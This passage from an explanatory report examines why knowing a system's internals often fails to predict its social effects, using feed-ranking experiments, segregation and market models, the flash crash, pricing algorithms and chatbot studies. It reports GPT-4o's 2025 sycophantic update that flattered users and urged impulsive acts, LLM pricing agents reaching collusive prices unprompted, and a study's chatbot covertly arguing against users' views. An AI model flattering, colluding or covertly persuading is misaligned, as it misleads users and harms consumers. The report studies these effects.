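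Add News was the only ranker designed mainly to increase news knowledge rather than reduce polarisation. It had no significant effect on news knowledge, but its estimated effect on polarisation was the largest of the five. The reduction in polarisation was not wholly unexpected, because an earlier experiment in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side had also reduced it slightly. Participants with Add News also reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be unpleasant to read or that it displaced posts people valued.

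The effect on time spent differed by platform. On average, the same five sets of ranking rules reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase is unexpected if companies have already tuned their feeds to hold people's attention, since any change should then reduce the time people spend. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which announced the results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says it does not know why the effects differed, even though it knew the rules.

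More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that the rankers affected who dropped out, which makes the comparison between groups more trustworthy. Still, people willing to keep such an extension for months may not be typical users. The extension also could not change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. Stray and colleagues expect the effects to be larger if a platform adopted these rankers for everyone, partly because authors would adapt to them, but this experiment could not test that.

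### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule. A browser extension hid any post or comment on Facebook, X or Reddit if a classifier predicted that at least a third of people would call it toxic. Toxic meant rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. For half of the people with the filter, the extension also hid posts that portrayed others as inferior or not belonging. The main analysis covers 664 American desktop users over six weeks. Some took part during the 2024 election campaign and others in the summer of 2025.

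The researchers describe the net effect on mental health as "unclear ex ante", meaning that theory did not settle it in advance. Removing insults might make the world look kinder and improve people's mood. But people also see hostile exchanges between friends and political allies, and hiding these might leave users feeling cut off. Seeing others behave badly might also make users feel better about themselves.

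Mental health got worse. An index of anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from about the 50th percentile of symptoms to the 56th. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on one of the questionnaires rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts at about the same rate for some of the control group had no effect on their mental health, so the harm seems to have come from removing toxic posts and not from shortening or disrupting the feed.

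The researchers' main explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations among people with the filter. The harm was also greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from acquaintances, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions centre on topics instead of personal ties. These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove it. Fewer people answered the loneliness questions because the researchers added them only after the main survey of the first wave.

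The overall result also needs replication. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the main analysis, although the filter did not seem to affect who dropped out. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which included a ranker that also targeted toxic posts, found no effect on well-being. But that ranker moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them, and the study used a questionnaire about feeling cheerful and rested instead of clinical symptom scales. Either difference, or chance, could explain the conflict. Even though the rule was very simple, a forecaster would have had good arguments for expecting an effect in either direction.

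### Did anyone predict the results?

The fairest test of whether these effects were predictable would compare them with written forecasts of their direction and size, made beforehand. None of these experiments appears to have had such forecasts. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the registration for the Ranking Challenge, lists ten main outcomes and how the team would measure them, but does not give the direction or size of any expected change. The closest substitutes are the hypotheses that researchers stated in other studies and what they designed the new rankers to do.

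| Change to the feed | Expected result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | Less polarisation | No detectable change |
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | Less political knowledge and lower turnout | No detectable change |
| No reshared posts on Facebook | Less polarisation | No detectable change |
| No reshared posts on Facebook | Less knowledge of the election | Less news knowledge among participants, but no clear change after weighting to represent all users |
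| Fewer or more hostile posts on X | Warmer or colder feelings towards the other party | As expected |
| Four rankers meant to reduce polarisation | Less polarisation | In the expected direction for all four, significant for one |
| Add News | More news knowledge | No detectable change |

This is a poor record, particularly since most of these predictions were only about the direction of the effect. Milli and colleagues did better in their 2023 audit of Twitter's feed, when they predicted that it would show people angrier and more partisan tweets. We would expect this if people's exposure is easier to predict than their response to it. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers a handful of hypotheses from different researchers. Also, where a study detected no change, the expected effect may have been real but too small to measure.

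The predictions that held up best had few steps between the posts and the outcome. Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile posts about political opponents people saw, then asked how they felt about those opponents. For Add News to increase knowledge, people had to read the inserted articles, remember them and then recognise the particular events in the survey. The forecast can fail at any of these steps, because each depends on how people behave.

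### Small effects and different measures

These studies may disagree less than they seem to. An effect of 0.027 standard deviations moves a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 51st. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of switching X's algorithm on, but judging from their published figures, they could not have ruled out an effect of that size in either direction, so their result and the small reduction in the Ranking Challenge could both be right.

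Chance could also account for some of the findings. If a study tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the treatment affects none of them, there is still about a 40% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). In the Ranking Challenge, the effects on user experience and on time spent on X passed a stricter 1% test, while the effect on polarisation passed only the 5% test. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, which makes the polarisation effect more believable. Gauthier and colleagues reduced the risk of a chance finding by combining their questions on policy and current events into one index, and the effect on that index also passed a 1% test.

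What researchers measure matters just as much. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had a political effect because they asked about policies and events then in the news. If they had asked only about party loyalty and feelings towards each party, they would have concluded that it had none. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that short-term changes to a product rarely affect survey measures of stable attitudes. The Meta experiments may therefore have missed changes in less settled opinions. So any report that a feed "did not change attitudes" should always list the attitudes that researchers measured.

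Even a sound result may not hold once the platform changes. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, points out that nobody can repeat the Meta experiments because the platforms have changed so much. Instagram, for example, moved to a far more algorithmic feed in 2021, after the study had ended. Gauthier and colleagues limit their findings to X in the summer of 2023, a year before its owner, Elon Musk, publicly endorsed Trump. X has since replaced the ranking algorithm they tested, and many of its users have spent three more years following accounts.

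## What happens when many people and many systems respond to one another?

In the feed experiments, researchers changed what some people saw while their friends and everyone else on the platform carried on as before. The effects of a change that reaches everyone are harder to forecast because people also respond to one another, as the drivers on the country road did without meaning to. Social scientists and, more recently, computer scientists have studied this using simple, fully known rules of behavior, and the results for the whole group are often still hard to foresee.

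### Mild preferences and divided neighbourhoods

The classic example is a model of where people choose to live, from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Models of Segregation* (1969). He simulated two groups whose members move according to the mix of their neighbours. In a common version, each person occupies one square of a grid and moves if too few of the neighbours in the eight surrounding squares belong to their own group. Even if everyone would be content in a mixed area, the groups can end up living almost entirely apart, because each move changes the mix for both the old and the new neighbours.

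In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) also analysed areas with fixed boundaries. An invented example of this kind shows how much can depend on one chance event. A district has 100 homes, 50 with green households and 50 with blue. One green household will stay as long as at least 1% of the homes are green, another needs 2%, another 3%, and so on up to 50%. Blue households don't mind the mix and take any home that becomes free. Everyone is content at the start, but then one green household leaves for a job in another city.

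| Green household that gets the job | Green households left in the end |
|---|---|
| The one that needs 50% | 49 |
| The one that needs 25% | 24 |
| The one that needs 1% | 0 |

If the most demanding household leaves, the green share falls to 49%, which is enough for all the others. If the most tolerant one leaves instead, the share also falls to 49%, but then the household that needs 50% moves out. That leaves 48%, which is too low for the household that needs 49%, and the departures continue until no green household remains.

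A forecaster could interview every household, learn its exact rule and still not know which of these outcomes to expect, because the outcome also depends on who is about to get a job elsewhere, and the rules don't include that. If she knew that too, she could quickly calculate the outcome.

It is just as hard to work backwards from a group's behavior to its members' preferences. Schelling used his models to ask how much we can infer about those preferences from a group's segregation, and a district can be divided even if nobody wanted that. But a model that can produce segregation doesn't show how any real city became segregated. An online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. For example, the model leaves out laws that kept groups apart.

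### One display rule, eight sets of hits

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how real people influence one another. They built a website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands, and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site popular with American teenagers. Participants could listen to the songs, rate them and download them.

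A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site assigned these people at random to one of eight "worlds", and the download counts in each world included only downloads made there. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

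The researchers did this twice, with different participants. In the first experiment, the site showed the songs in a grid, in random order. In the second, it listed them in one column, with the most downloaded at the top. In both experiments, each world had about 700 participants, and about 1,400 other people chose songs without seeing the download counts.

In both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured this by averaging the difference in each song's share of all downloads between pairs of worlds. Two groups of 700 would differ a little by chance even without influence, so the researchers repeatedly split the independent group in half and compared the halves. The differences between worlds were significantly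 larger than those between the halves.

Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the site sorted songs by popularity. This comparison is less reliable because the two experiments recruited participants from different parts of the recruiting site. The participants were 36% female in the first experiment and 74% female in the second.

Someone who knew that the site sorted songs by downloads could have predicted that sorting would make the hits bigger, and someone who also knew which songs the independent group had chosen could have made a rough guess at the winners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but nearly any other result was possible. In the first experiment, each world averaged only about 17 downloads per song by the end, so a few early downloads could put a song visibly ahead.

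Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not have removed this unpredictability. That must be right for anything the eight worlds had in common, such as the songs, the software and the kind of people who took part, because something that was the same in every world can't explain why their results differed. A forecaster who knew every participant's taste and the order they would arrive in might have done better, but nobody has that information before a launch.

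In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed some of the 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the true ranking of the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, so the same software produced different hits depending on the download counts it started with.

### Learners that influence the same outcome

Music Lab had one simple system and many people. In many markets, several systems each learn from data that the others have affected. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) extends the theory of performative prediction from one model to several. In one of its examples, hedge funds all forecast the same prices and move them by trading on their forecasts.

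Each learner in their model predicts an outcome from a few features. It gives each feature a weight, and its weights add up to 1. The outcome is

y = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − λ₂θ₂ − … − λₙθₙ) · x + noise,

where x is the list of features, θ₀ describes how the outcome would depend on them without the learners, θᵢ is the list of weights that learner i uses, and λᵢ is that learner's influence. For hedge funds, λᵢ could stand for a fund's capital. The minus signs mean that the more weight the learners give to a feature, the less the outcome follows it, much as a quick road stops being quick once the apps recommend it.

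In every round, each learner calculates how its error would change if it gave each feature a little more weight. It then multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger for more useful features, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. The step size η (eta) sets how far the weights move in one round.

Piliouras and Yu prove that a fixed number of learners with fixed influence converge to a stable set of models if every step size is small enough and some technical conditions hold. In the setting they study, this stable set also gives the lowest total loss. The proof uses a single quantity that depends on all the learners' weights and has its only minimum at the stable set. If the learners adjusted continuously, this quantity would fall until they reached that set, and learners that take small enough steps stay close to the continuous path.

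They also prove that for any fixed step size, however small, the learners can behave chaotically once their total influence L = λ₁ + … + λₙ is large enough. This is compatible with their earlier theorem, which guarantees a safe step size for any given group of learners, because that step size may be too large for a more influential group.

### Why the twentieth learner matters

A small case shows how stability is lost. Suppose there are two features that are uncorrelated and equally informative in every way, and that all the learners start with the same weights and use the same η. They then stay identical forever, so we need to follow only one number, the weight p that each of them gives to the first feature. Piliouras and Yu's equations reduce to

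next p/(1 − p) = p/(1 − p) × exp(−4η(1 + L)(p − ½)).

If p is exactly ½, it stays there. If p is ½ + e for some small error e, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) is about 4e, and the update subtracts 4η(1 + L)e from it. The next error is therefore about

(1 − η(1 + L)) × e.

The error shrinks as long as η(1 + L) is below 2. Above 2, each learner still makes a sensible correction, but because they all make it at once, they overcorrect so much that each error is larger than the last and has the opposite sign.

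With η = 0.1 and an influence of 1 per learner, η(1 + L) reaches 2 when there are 19 learners. The approximation is inconclusive at exactly 2. The same equation describes drivers choosing between two roads, and *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proves that it still converges at this point, so the cycle starts when a twentieth learner joins.

| Learners | η(1 + L) | Weight on the first feature in the long run |
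|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | Settles at 0.50 |
| 19 | 2.0 | Settles at 0.50, but very slowly |
| 20 | 2.1 | Alternates between 0.31 and 0.69 |
| 40 | 4.1 | Alternates between 0.02 and 0.98 |

The twentieth learner has the same code, step size and starting weights as the other nineteen. An analyst who inspected it could find η but not L, because L depends on how many other learners there are and how strongly their predictions affect the world. Slower learning raises the number of learners needed to start the cycle but does not prevent it. With η = 0.01, the cycle starts with the 200th learner.

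This depends on each new learner adding influence. If 40 funds divided the capital that 10 funds had before, L and the outcome would stay the same. So we can't forecast whether a market will be stable just by counting the systems in it.

### What it takes to get chaos

The cycle in the table is regular, and adding more learners never makes it chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues prove that when the two options are symmetric, the equation either converges or alternates between two values, apart from a few exceptional starting points.

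Piliouras and Yu's proof of chaos assumes two features, a common step size and learners that all start with the same model. The features must be unequal, so that the balance point stays away from ½ as the total influence grows. The total influence must also exceed some threshold L*, but the theorem doesn't give its value. Piliouras and Yu show that above L* the equation has a cycle that repeats every three rounds. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that any continuous one-dimensional rule with such a cycle also has cycles of every other length and is chaotic, meaning that infinitely many starting points have paths that keep coming very close to one another and then separating again.

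In one of Piliouras and Yu's simulations, the features have variances of 3 and 7, η is 0.05 and L is 14. The balance point is then 0.7. Their equation gives these weights for two nearby starting points:

| Round | Start at 0.20 | Start at 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

By the ninth round, a difference of 0.01 has grown to 0.14. A forecaster who knows the equation exactly but can only roughly measure the starting weights will soon be unable to predict what the learners are doing.

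Real learners don't start out identical, and we shouldn't assume that a market is chaotic because this model can be. But Chotibut and colleagues extend their results on drivers to mixed populations and any number of roads, so the instability isn't limited to identical learners choosing between two options.

### Who influences whom

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, use a table of who affects whom instead of adding all the influence into one total, which treats every learner as affecting every other. Each entry in the table is an upper limit on how far one learner's best model moves when another learner's deployed model moves by one unit. The learners they study retrain fully in each round instead of taking small steps.

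Suppose Lender A is large, Lender B is small, and neither affects its own data. Changing A's model by one unit shifts B's best model by up to 2 units, while changing B's model by one unit shifts A's best model by up to 0.1 units. A one-unit change at A therefore comes back through B as at most 0.2 units, so repeated retraining settles down. If B gained enough customers to raise that 0.1 to 0.6, the change could come back as 1.2 units, and retraining might never settle.

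For larger groups, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that retraining converges if the spectral radius of the table, which measures how much changes can grow per round in the long run, is below 1. Above 1, they show only that some systems fail, whatever learning rule the learners use, so a value above 1 means that instability is possible but not certain.

Earlier tests used a single overall measure and could wrongly suggest that retraining would not converge. If each of ten learners affects only the next one in a ring, with a strength of 0.9, the spectral radius is 0.9 and retraining converges. But the older measure that Mahrous and Di Pietro compare with theirs is about 2.8, far above its limit of 1.

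As with a single model, this test depends on both the loss functions and how borrowers respond. When B gained customers, the entry changed although nobody had edited either lender's code.

### Are the averages still predictable?

Chaos rules out exact forecasts of distant rounds, but it may leave averages predictable. In the chaotic example, the weights average 0.71 over the first 17 rounds from one starting point and 0.72 from the other. In the long run both averages approach 0.7, the balance point. Chotibut and colleagues prove that with this equation the average always approaches the balance point, whether the weights converge, cycle or behave chaotically.

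In each round, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) changes by a fixed multiple of the gap between p and the balance point. This logarithm stays within limits, so the gaps above and below the balance point must cancel out over time.

This is a success for prediction, but it doesn't extend to every average. Suppose there are two identical roads on which travel time is proportional to the number of drivers. With the same settings as for 40 learners, 2% of drivers take the first road one day and 98% take it the next. On average each road carries half of the traffic, as it would in equilibrium. But nearly everyone is on the crowded road every day, so the average travel time is 93% higher than with an even split. Chotibut and colleagues prove that as demand grows, the average travel time approaches the worst possible value, twice the optimum. A planner could use the equilibrium to forecast the wear on each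 road, but not how long people will spend in traffic.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a much more general result for no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over time becomes at least as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If a company runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it has deployed, this mixture is performatively stable, up to an error that shrinks with time. The result holds however people respond, even if a small change in the model makes their response jump, and also when several learners affect one another's data.

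Like other stability results, this one doesn't show whether people will be better off. It also doesn't apply to the unstable learners above. With a fixed step size, their regret stops shrinking to zero once the cycles begin. Reducing the step size over time would eventually fix this, but Chotibut and colleagues show that the chaos beforehand can last arbitrarily long, and that it never ends if the population grows fast enough to offset the smaller steps.

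Music Lab shows another problem with averages. Better songs did better on average across the eight worlds, but a band releases its song in only one world. An accurate average over many possible outcomes may be of little use to people who have to live with just one.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At one point the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

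The report describes an automated program that a large investor used to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

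All this trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next, and if 40,000 did, it would sell 3,600. Much of the volume came from the same contracts passing back and forth, although heavy volume usually suggests that there are plenty of buyers. The program finished in about 20 minutes. When the same investor had earlier made a sale of similar size, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

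Anyone who inspected the selling program could have seen that it had no price limit and would sell faster as trading volume rose. That would have justified a warning, and perhaps a different design. But the same program might have done little harm on a calmer day with more buyers. Inspection would not have shown how many buyers would withdraw that afternoon, or that other firms' software would trade the contracts back and forth so quickly.

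The causes of the crash are still disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. If his orders did contribute, someone who fully understood the selling program would still have lacked another part of the explanation.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

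Interacting systems can also settle into a steady pattern that nobody programmed. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each seller keeps a table that estimates how profitable each available price would be, given what all sellers charged in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the result.

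The researchers didn't instruct the algorithms to collude, and the algorithms could communicate only through their prices. In most of the experiments, they still ended up earning roughly 70 to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought over ordinary competition. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. A seller therefore gained nothing by undercutting its rival.

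Inspection would have been more useful here than in the flash crash. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, each table has only 3,375 entries, and a regulator who read a trained one could have found that the seller using it responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price. She could not have predicted the market price from that table alone, because it also depends on what the rival charges. With both tables, she could have worked out every later price, provided the sellers had stopped learning. She would have learned much less from the learning code alone, which contains no prices and no mention of punishment.

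Language models can produce similar results without the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4, now several generations old, set prices. The agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. To predict the prices, a regulator who understood GPT-4 completely would still have needed to know each seller's instructions and which other agents its agent would face in the market.

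## Does the same gap appear with chatbots and other language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from feeds, navigation apps and simple learning programs. Chatbots are a useful test because interpretability researchers study the language models behind them more than any other kind of system. Nobody has complete knowledge of these models, so no study can show directly what such knowledge would fail to predict. One case, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, is relevant to the models' internals because researchers have since found a way to measure the trait that caused the problem. The studies of persuasion, laboratory work, science and loneliness are less direct, because they compare what a model could do, or how someone had set it up, with what then happened to people.

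### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the new version because it had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

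OpenAI updates its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed memory and how the model used recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

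A modest change in the weights can do this. In an invented example, a user describes a risky business plan, and the model can reply candidly or flatter him. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
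| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favours candour at 30% but favours flattery at 40%. To find the tipping point, an analyst with the weights would also need users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down scores. So even the training of this model depended on how people responded.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no evaluation that tracked it before a launch. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

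After two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Observing people can be misleading if a company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test gave misleading results because it measured whether users liked the answers, not how the answers affected them. In its first statement, which also appears on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Twitter's engagement feed had a similar problem, since users did not prefer the political tweets that it picked for them.

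OpenAI also says it had not paid enough attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet. The company could learn about this change in use from its users, but not by examining GPT-4o.

### Measuring flattery inside a model

A few months after the withdrawal, researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, published a method for finding traits such as sycophancy inside a network. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The model then produces some answers that show the trait and others that do not, and the researchers average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages is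 the trait's persona vector, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Suppose, unrealistically, that each activation had only two numbers. If flattering answers averaged (3, 1) and candid ones (1, 1), the persona vector would be the difference between them, (2, 0), so only the first number would matter for flattery. If an update then shifted a model's typical answer from (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4), the model would have moved towards flattery by half the distance between those two averages.

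Researchers can also use the vector to change the model's behaviour, by adding a multiple of it to the activations *h* while the model is running:

new *h* = *h* + αv.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. With α = −0.5, the answer at (2.5, 4) moves back to (1.5, 4). Steering tests whether changing the internal direction changes what the model writes, so it goes beyond showing a correlation. Later work extended the method to several traits at once. One team made ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions that psychologists use, and showed that adding and subtracting them can combine traits.

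With such a vector for GPT-4o, OpenAI could have run the old and new versions on the same prompts and compared their positions along it. A clear shift would have identified the problem before release, and much more precisely than a tester's feeling that the model was slightly off. The size of that shift is unknown, since neither company reports measuring it for the April update.

Someone would still have had to choose sycophancy as a trait to measure, but a company could routinely check dozens of traits, because creating a vector requires only a written description of the trait. A much simpler test might also have worked. OpenAI could have given the model a hundred bad business plans and counted how many it praised, and after the withdrawal it did start adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. The flattery itself was therefore the kind of failure that more knowledge of the model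 can fix, whether from its activations or its answers.

### From flattering answers to affected people

OpenAI could not have learned from a persona vector's warning how many people the update would affect, or how. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality. Suppose 100 million of them used the new version before OpenAI withdrew it, and 2% of those, or two million people, asked about a serious personal decision. If one in ten of them got a noticeably more approving answer because of the update, that would be 200,000 people.

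| Share of the 200,000 who act differently as a result | People who act differently |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 |

All of these numbers except the weekly audience are invented. The model is the same in every row. An engineer who knew what people were asking could estimate the one-in-ten figure by running the two versions on a realistic sample of questions. To estimate the share who act differently, she would have to follow people after they closed the app.

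She would also need to know whether their choices turned out well. Encouragement could push one person to quit a good job and help another leave a bad one. The size of a shift along a persona vector is a distance between lists of numbers, and nothing in the model converts that distance into a number of jobs lost or marriages ended.

### Superhuman persuasion and a one-point shift

Researchers have measured persuasion better than any other ability, both as a skill and for its effect in something like ordinary use. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured the skill in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without knowing which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI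 about a non-political topic.

The AI systems moved people's ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours each and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

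Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the quantity of text it produced. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people, which also found that including more facts helped. Tailoring arguments to each person's attitudes and background, which people have worried about for years, did not help much.

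A model's ability to persuade depends on how a company deploys it as well as on its weights. If two companies offered the same model, the version that gave long, instant replies would probably persuade people more than the version that gave short, slow ones.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

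| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The single conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Perhaps people rarely raised the policy, or perhaps a few sentences slipped into a chat about something else are less convincing than a sustained argument. The two totals fit either explanation, and in both cases the way people used the chatbot limited its effect. A forecaster with complete knowledge of the model could have predicted what it would argue once someone mentioned the policy, but not how often people would mention it.

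Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results, since their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and few people would talk that long outside a paid study. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

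### Reaching people and convincing them

Political scientists have long split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this split to chatbots. In an invented example, a campaign sends a video to 1,000 voters. Half of them watch it and 2% of those change their minds, which makes ten people. The campaign then invites another 1,000 voters to talk to a chatbot. Only 5% do, and 10% of those change their minds, which makes five people. The chatbot is five times as persuasive among the people it reaches, but it changes half as many minds because it reaches far fewer people.

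Chatbots may do better in practice than in this example. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a campaign would pay $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving is far smaller than "superhuman persuasion" might suggest. Simon thinks attention will remain the bottleneck for the foreseeable future.

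People's response also depends on what they believe about the chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them. This reduced its effect by an estimated two points or more on each of the 60 policy issues tested. The researchers had picked issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before, so the reduction might be smaller on others. This experiment is closer to a direct test of the report's question than the other persuasion studies are, because the disclosure changed what people knew but not the model, so the network could not account for the difference between the groups. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated, by contrast, has not been found to make them less persuasive.

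In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power in these studies has not carried over to the real world at all. The covert experiment partly supports this claim, but it tested only one economic policy and one covert method. The absence of visible effects elsewhere is weaker evidence. If chatbots had moved opinion by one percentage point during an election, which can be enough to decide a close race, that shift would be very hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else in the campaign.

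### Where the help runs out

An ability can also fail to produce the expected result because other parts of the task are difficult. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, one group worked with only the internet, and the other also had the leading language models of mid-2025. Such models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests.

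Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core set of laboratory tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to about 2.6 times that rate. The trial also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. But it does show that a high score on written questions was a poor basis for predicting what beginners would achieve in a laboratory.

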